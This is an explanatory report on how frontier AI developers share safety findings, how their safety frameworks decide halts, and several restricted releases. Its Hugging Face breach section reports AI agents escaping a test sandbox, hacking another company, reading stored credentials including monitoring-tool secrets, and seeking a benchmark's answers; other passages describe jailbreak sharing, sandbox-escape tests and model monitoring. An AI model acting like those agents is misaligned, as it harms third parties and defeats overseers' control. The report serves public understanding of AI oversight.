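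The companies modeled the new body on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine firms and bar individual brokers, and a federal agency supervises it. The new body would have no federal supervisor, and the companies had not decided what it could do to a developer that broke its rules. It could therefore share much of FINRA's structure but lack the powers that make firms obey FINRA.

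According to 李, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety incidents, define how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. None of these tasks involves exchanging findings as the Forum does, but they could make such exchanges more useful, because a warning is easier to act on when both companies run the same tests. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work for the US government, but some members doubted that it had enough resources.

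Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the standards could later cover their models if those became capable enough. Meta already belongs to the Forum, so it could receive jailbreaks from companies whose testing standards it does not follow. Some people in the industry worried that the body would make it harder for competitors, especially open-weight developers, to influence the rules. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies solve much, and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes set them up mainly to respond to public concern.

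### Information hazards

The more people have a working attack, the more likely it is to leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak before everyone has fixed the flaw, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, with five recipients and about 26% with 30. These figures are invented, and the chances would not be independent if one criminal group targeted several companies, but the example shows why a developer might share with five companies and refuse to share with 30.

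Withholding a jailbreak has risks too, since a criminal may find it without help. Whether to share it depends on how likely that is, how many models it works on and how quickly the recipients can fix it. A criminal could probably find a jailbreak that took a tester an hour, so other developers should hear about it soon. One that took a team of specialists several months is safer to hold back while the team looks for a fix.

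The main remedy is to reveal a finding in stages. A developer can begin with a severity rating, like the ones OpenAI is working on with other companies, and send the prompts only to those who need them. It can also keep the prompts private and run them on the other company's model, as Gray Swan offered to do with its full set of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum plans to use its channel for tools and resources too sensitive to publish.

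Waiting to publish until developers have fixed the problem works better for some findings than others. A jailbreak loses most of its value to criminals once developers have fixed it. But if a model has produced a workable plan for a more dangerous virus, fixing the model doesn't make the plan safe to publish. The developer can instead tell its competitors that the model has this ability and describe its test, without sharing what the model wrote.

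### Trade secrets

A finding may also reveal how a company builds its models. The best recent example concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an evaluation group, internal training data, interviews with staff and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

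*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase.

Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing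 what they covered. Mowshowitz especially regretted losing the analysis of bottlenecks, because bottlenecks could determine whether the acceleration continues.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one. If the evidence showed competitors how to speed up their own research, publishing it could leave everyone less time to work on safety. But the evidence would also be commercially valuable to those competitors, so a commercial motive alone would have led to the same redactions. Someone who has not seen the evidence cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

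The private evidence differed somewhat from what Anthropic had told the public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was not false, but it made the company sound more certain than it was.

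One remedy is to let an independent reader see everything and report on what the public is missing, as METR has done several times. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its public review. Such a reader can also disagree with the company. After reading the private August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

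Outside review of companies' safety reports has limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. A reviewer may also not examine whether the company was right to keep information secret. METR did not do so for Anthropic's February 2026 report, which relied heavily on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such reviews are not yet routine across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

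Independent review also helps the public more than it helps competitors. OpenAI could learn from METR's assessment that Anthropic had roughly doubled the pace of its research, but not how to measure the pace of its own. Jailbreaks are easier to share because a company can usually send the prompt without revealing how it trained the model.

### Tests that cannot be compared

A warning that includes only a score can mislead if the company receiving it measures failures differently from the company that sent it. Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts. A company that counts single attempts reports a 2% failure rate. Another company gives the attacker 50 tries at each question and counts a failure if any of them works. If the tries are independent, it reports 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, for the same model and attack. Filters, grading rules and the instructions given to the model can also make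 scores differ, as the 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

The quickest remedy is to send the test along with the score, so the recipient can run it on its own model. If sharing the test would reveal too much, the sender can at least state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, how many attempts it allowed and how it graded the answers.

Common standards would help with the scores that companies publish. According to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are already working on one, 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming of language models and has James Gealy of SaferAI as its editor. The planned Standards Authority might produce others.

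However, companies that all rely on standard tests will tend to miss the same flaws. Developers would do better to use common tests for comparing models and keep their own methods for finding new problems.

### Fear of triggering a reporting duty

Some laws require developers to report serious incidents, and a company may worry that telling its competitors about a problem will trigger that requirement. Suppose an agent at developer A gets out of a test environment for ten minutes and does no harm. A could warn other developers so that they check for the same weakness. But a regulator might later treat the warning as proof that A knew about a reportable incident and missed the deadline, so A's lawyers may well advise it to say nothing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to reporting requirements.

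Its remedy is to keep the two systems apart and legally protect companies that share responsibly. US aviation has a precedent. Pilots can report near misses to NASA in confidence and get some protection from penalties, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

Protection should cover telling competitors about an accident, but any duty to report the accident itself should remain. Without this exception, a company could share a serious incident through the voluntary channel and argue that it no longer had to tell the government. The Forum does not propose letting companies do this, but its members are the companies that would have to report, so they would benefit from the narrow definitions and realistic deadlines it prefers. Its case for realistic deadlines is still good, because a company that must explain an incident before it has found the cause is likely to get the explanation wrong.

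### Developers outside the Forum

Even a perfect agreement among six companies would leave out much of the industry. Alibaba and xAI, for example, had models in the Gray Swan competition, but neither was on the Forum's list of participants in May 2026. Outside companies may benefit a lot from warnings, since attacks that break a strong model often work on weaker ones, and may also know about attacks that the members have not seen.

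In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the scheme and did not report that a pilot had begun. A larger group makes leaks more likely and trust harder to maintain. It also raises the question of whether Chinese developers could join. Under a US Senate bill, the threats that American AI companies could discuss with each other include attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, Claims Journal reported. Companies that want to warn each other about Chinese competitors are unlikely to share a channel with them.

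A warning is also less useful to developers of open-weight models. They can add a filter to the version they run on their own servers and train the next model to resist the attack, but they cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded, where a leaked prompt will keep working. A test they can run before release is more useful to them than a list of attacks that arrives afterwards. Forum members could send them evaluation datasets and defensive training examples while keeping the most dangerous prompts to themselves.

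## When company safety frameworks call for withholding a release

A developer that learns of a danger in its model, whether from its own tests or from a competitor, has to decide what to do about the launch. Its safety framework should settle much of that decision before the model is ready to release, but how firmly it does so depends on the wording. OpenAI's rule for its most dangerous models is to "halt further development", but it "could adjust" its requirements if a rival releases something dangerous first. Anthropic used to promise not to release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors.

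### The common design

Under most frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, sets a capability threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold, and holds back any model that crosses it until suitable safeguards are in place. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 described safeguards for released models, but only nine had capability thresholds. The dangers they covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

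Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset warning scores, and staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on how someone could cause severe harm with the model, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or propose different safeguards.

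OpenAI can release the model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It doesn't say how unlikely such harm has to be, so one member of the group might accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and another only one in 100,000. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI leaves out the level of assurance it needs. The same review describes the framework as clearly better than the version it replaced, partly because OpenAI now covers the risk of a misaligned model during internal use.

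### What triggers a halt

The table compares five developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) draw on METR's comparison and describe those companies' policies as of December 2025.

| Developer | Trigger | Operative words | What the halt covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | A model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safety measures | "will delay" | Development and release |
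| Anthropic, all other cases | Anthropic's own judgement | "would strongly consider pausing" | Development, release or both |
| OpenAI, High level (version 2, April 2025) | Safeguards do not yet reduce the risk enough | "do not deploy" | Release, and for cybersecurity also large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical level | OpenAI has not yet specified good enough safeguards | "halt further development" | Development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
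| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | A model reaches a "critical capability level" before suitable safeguards are ready | Such a model "may pose heightened risk" | Development and release |
| Meta | A critical risk that Meta cannot reduce | "will stop development" | Development and release |
| xAI | A dangerous ability appears before suitable safeguards are ready | Thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Release only |

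Meta's "will stop" is a firm commitment, but it applies only after Meta has concluded that it can't reduce the risk, and a company with a product to launch may be slow to conclude that. xAI relies on numerical benchmarks more than most developers do, which should make its decisions easier to check, but the wording "may utilize" leaves it free not to apply those benchmarks.

Anthropic's rules are the most complicated. For each threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters and continual attempts to break them. It recommends that developers across the industry "make a strong argument"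 that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't promise to delay a release if it falls short.

Anthropic promises to delay only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes close to this description, so the promises could apply soon.

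If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it "will delay" development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may also stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the delay can end without the model becoming any safer. If instead every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if two competitors are level with Anthropic and one is careful while the other is careless, because Anthropic has no lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. Outsiders would probably most want to know what Anthropic would do in this situation.

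Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in November 2026 it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and denied that an incident had prompted it. Anthropic seems to have used its general freedom to pause rather than acting under either of the promises to delay.

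OpenAI's "halt" requirement is also less strict than it looks. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it slowed the model's development without halting it, and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. But OpenAI's rule requires a halt only until the company has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it may never have to stop if it writes the standard quickly enough.

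OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the old framework, and it does not appear to have published a new one before Astra's launch that week. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards publicly, but nobody outside the company could compare them with a standard it had set beforehand.

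Two developers facing similar risks can also interpret their own rules quite differently. OpenAI paused some model work that August, days after Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Either company may have been right about its own models, but outsiders can't tell from the frameworks.

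OpenAI has since moved towards requiring evidence at each stage of a model's life. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November it described three stages: research, internal use and external release. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Reviewing evidence at each stage could catch dangers that no threshold covers, but it also leaves more to the reviewers' judgement.

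### Who decides, and who can overrule them

The chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic take part in the final decision on whether to release a model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose makes that decision and can accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision.

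Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to go ahead with a release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. They need explicit approval from both bodies if they justify going ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks. The strictest check therefore applies to the argument that a company under commercial pressure would find most tempting, but it doesn't apply if the two officers simply judge the risk to be low.

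Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that OpenAI has not committed itself to any particular protective practice. The leadership's power to accept remaining risk supports their argument. Still, OpenAI has to produce reports, hear a recommendation and disclose its reasons for a major release, which makes it harder to launch recklessly without anyone noticing. The value of these requirements depends on the people who carry them out. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

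A company can also change its safety framework. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public might get no advance notice. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes, and the leadership decides whether to adopt them.

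### How the promises changed from 2023 to 2026

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In May 2025, the company still described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)).

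The company had loosened some of the details by then. In October 2024, it doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin, so that they would give warning well before further training could push a model over a threshold. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to set such a margin with confidence.

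In the same update, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had broken the letter of its first policy in several ways. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully more dangerous. The missing techniques seem more serious than the delay, because if a test understates what a model can do, the pause rule can fail to apply when it should.

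The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argued mainly that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. It also argued that listing exact safeguards for future models years in advance had proved too rigid.

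Critics replied that the original promise had been unconditional. They argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if others accepted similar rules, it could have said so in 2023. This complaint is separate from the claim that the new policy is worse, because someone could accept Anthropic's reasoning about competition and still think it wrong to drop a promise that employees and the public had relied on. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so it could have reasoned the same way then.

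The strength of this reasoning depends mostly on what a careful company achieves by staying at the frontier. Stopping alone could leave everyone worse off if the company's safety research spreads to competitors and its example leads them to adopt better practices. But if its progress mainly pushes competitors to move faster, the same argument can justify continuing at almost any level of risk. A promise to pause matters most when the company has the most to lose by keeping it, which is also when this argument for breaking it sounds most convincing.

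After readers of the new policy asked whether Anthropic could still pause when its promises didn't require it to, the company clarified in April 2026 that it could. In July it narrowed the threshold for automated research. The threshold no longer covers a case where AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI tools doubled it, keeping the overall pace constant. Anthropic excludes this case, even though AI is responsible for half the progress, because it says the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

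OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework removed political persuasion, which OpenAI said did not meet its definition of severe harm, and left it to other policies. The revision added AI self-improvement as a separate category, with a halt at the Critical level. It also gave the first detailed account of what OpenAI might do if a competitor released a dangerous model.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

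OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that this policy drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 81% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, since 19 attempts in 100 would succeed on OpenAI's model instead of one. But OpenAI could argue that criminals would use the rival's model anyway, so weakening its own safeguards adds little risk.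 If every developer accepted that argument, all of their safeguards would fall to about the level of the least careful developer's.

In ordinary decisions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step, so a rival's release could make a launch easier to approve without any public announcement.

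A company can limit this drift by comparing its models to a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the help its models give with biological weapons to what the tools of 2021 offered, so a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make OpenAI's look less dangerous. Anthropic suggests a similar baseline, the best AI models of 2023, for judging help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Meta's thresholds depend on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If Meta counts other companies' models among the existing alternatives, each release by a competitor could lower the risk rating of Meta's next model.

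Anthropic has also written that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The statement comes from an Anthropic Institute essay about AI that designs its own successors, not from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it covers developing models as well as releasing them. The word "expect" makes it a forecast, so Anthropic could fail to fulfil it without breaking any rule. The essay acknowledges that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed end and someone to judge both, but Anthropic's statement specifies none of these.

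Five months after Felstead's article, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he wanted the industry to slow down. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The two positions can fit together if he meant only that a pause is infeasible without a way to verify it, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with expecting to join one.

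### The Seoul promise

Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, made the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above their thresholds. The promise has no exception for cases where rivals go ahead. Anthropic's present policy is hard to reconcile with this, because Anthropic now says that it cannot commit to its industry-wide standards unless others follow them too. It could answer that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, and that it has chosen new ones.

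The clearest lapses are failures to publish a framework as promised. Only twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR, so at least eight of the twenty that had promised to had not. The six frameworks that do not include both kinds of halt condition also fall short of the Seoul text, which covers development as well as deployment.

A breach of the central promise would be much harder to prove. An outsider would have to show that a company went ahead after judging that its model was over a threshold and that its safeguards were inadequate. No company appears to have admitted doing this. The nearest public case is Astra, which OpenAI kept developing when it thought the model might be Critical and released after rating it Critical. But OpenAI had concluded by then that its safeguards were sufficient, and the Seoul text allowed it to make that judgment itself.

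## Releases that were delayed or restricted

Developers held models back before any of them had a safety framework. By 2026 most had one, but only one of that year's three main cases, the delay of GPT-6 Astra, followed a written rule in a framework. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview on its own judgement, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to.

### GPT-2 in 2019

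In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. The company published a small version but withheld the full 1.5-billion-weight version, citing "safety and security concerns", according to a news report quoted in kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026). OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

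OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the nine months before the full release, outside researchers studied how believable people found the text, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In August, two computer science graduates published their own model of the same size as the full model, so OpenAI's decision kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

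When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It is hard to say whether the danger was never serious or the gradual release gave people time to prepare, because OpenAI had no threshold or forecast to compare the outcome with.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the public. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and built working attacks on them without human help. Such flaws are called zero-days because the software's maintainers have had no time to fix them. Mythos Preview had found thousands by the time Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave partners access to the model.

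In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser than the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had found flaws in Firefox 147 but had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus had found, with five attempts at each, and asked it to use them to run its own code. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and, over two versions of the test, built attacks on four different ones. Opus could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox, the layer that confines an attacker who gets in, so these attacks would have needed a further step to work on an ordinary user's browser.

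An outside tester found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The tester concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security. But it failed on a simulated industrial system and could not find a new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox.

Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Partners could buy access at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic monitored partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block them, because defenders often need to build an attack to prove that a flaw is real. It therefore relied mainly on its choice of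 partners to prevent misuse.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It assessed the model's hacking skills separately, and stated in a footnote to the system card that the policy was not the reason for withholding the model.

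It also gave no date or condition for ending the restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, noted that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release. For future public models with strong hacking skills, Anthropic planned to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a computer worm. In most cases, it also planned to block requests with some legitimate uses but a high potential for harm, such as developing an attack on a known flaw.

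OpenAI responded with its own restricted release. On 7 May it began giving a small group of vetted security teams access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model with fewer limits on security work, according to Machine Herald (2026). Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing".

Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Two months after announcing it, Anthropic released its successors, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore lasted long enough for Anthropic to put the protections it had described in April into a product.

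The benefit to defenders is harder to measure. A head start helps only if maintainers fix the flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Some of the thousands of flaws Mythos Preview found were still unfixed in June, though the number is unknown. Even when a patch exists, a hospital or power company can take months to install it, for a flaw that a model may have found in an hour.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

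Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

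OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and gave about 20 companies access to them. Accounts differ slightly on how much control the government had. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had approved the companies. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary.

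OpenAI's framework did not require a restricted release. The company rated Sol, the most powerful of the three, as High in cybersecurity, and it had been releasing models at that level since February. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the company had already spent several weeks finding and fixing weaknesses in the models' safeguards. The preview thus came after the main safety work, although officials and partners may have used it to run their own checks.

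OpenAI called the limit temporary and did not want such limits to become normal, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It hoped for a broad release within weeks. A post on its community forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave the release date as 9 July, and Automated Home reported that the public launch took place that day. The restriction had lasted 13 days. OpenAI probably lost little business to Anthropic, its closest competitor, in that time because export controls had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

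The preview appears to have produced no published test results, so its effect on safety is unknown. The preview also addressed only the risk from customers, but two days after the public launch, Sol took part in a break-in that started inside OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of almost 900 problems in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. The test environment had one route to the internet, a program that fetched and stored the software packages the tests needed. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in that program, used it to get out of the test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached the database that held the answers to the benchmark.

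*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out two days later. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, having reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model. Astra was not involved.

The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also broken into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Fortune (2026) reported that they had hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

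OpenAI missed two chances to act earlier. It wrote in its technical report on the incident that agents used the package program to communicate with each other in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Neither event met a capability threshold or involved a release decision. A rule to pause a test whenever agents broke into the equipment around it would have paused this one in early July, possibly before the agents got out.

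OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If so, customers using Sol could not have repeated it. The danger came from testing a capable model with reduced safeguards in an environment that could not contain it, and withholding the model from customers would not have helped.

### What OpenAI paused in August

OpenAI took three main measures that summer, with different causes and different conditions for ending.

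| | Training pause | Hold on larger training runs | Delay of Astra's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI held back | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, including Astra | Larger runs for future versions of Astra | Astra's launch, and internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| Cause | The Hugging Face breach | The breach and rapid progress in its research | Tests that could not rule out the Critical level |
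| Length | Two weeks | The main run resumed on 28 August | 7 August to 3 September |
| Condition for resuming | Better-secured systems and wider monitoring | Stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment | Safeguards that made severe harm sufficiently unlikely |

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers used the pause to secure the research systems, attack them in tests and extend monitoring.

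OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer because it wanted more evidence about how its models behaved before training them further. It ran smaller experiments to collect that evidence. Even after restarting the large run, it held back some smaller experimental runs.

The third measure began on the evening of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had definitely reached the Critical level until 1 September. If it had waited until then to apply the stricter rules, staff would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

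One of OpenAI's tests shows why those controls were needed. OpenAI gave its models 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses to confine models in its own systems. Astra broke through in ten of them and Sol in one. OpenAI has further layers of protection around such software, so breaking through it would not have been enough for Astra to escape.

OpenAI's clearest change over the summer was to expand monitoring. Before the breach, it had not monitored all the training and tests in which models used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and from 7 August for every use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to slower systems that examine its reasoning and actions. Staff who receive a serious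 alert are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

OpenAI's competitors did not join its pause, although Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their models during tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the decision and argued that developers should delay releases for as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

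Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long it delayed Astra's launch, because it had not announced a launch date. The only public measure is the 27 days between its first warning and the release. If OpenAI had always planned to launch in early September, customers waited little or no extra time, even though the company did real work internally.

### The grounds for releasing Astra

Astra was as dangerous as OpenAI had feared, but OpenAI released it because it judged that the safeguards were now good enough. The Safety Advisory Group and the leadership relied on an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI's system card contains a public summary of that report, without details that could help attackers.

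To prevent misuse by criminals, OpenAI relied on refusal training, filters and restrictions on suspicious accounts. It tested these safeguards by repeating old jailbreaks and searching for new ones. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks and added protections against them. Four private companies then tried to break the safeguards, with feedback on which layer had stopped each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

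OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's hacking capabilities. When asked to build a working demonstration of a software flaw, the ordinary version succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 92% under the wider permissions that OpenAI gives vetted defenders through its Daybreak programme. Ordinary users therefore couldn't access most of Astra's dangerous capabilities, as long as the safeguards held and OpenAI chose the defenders well.

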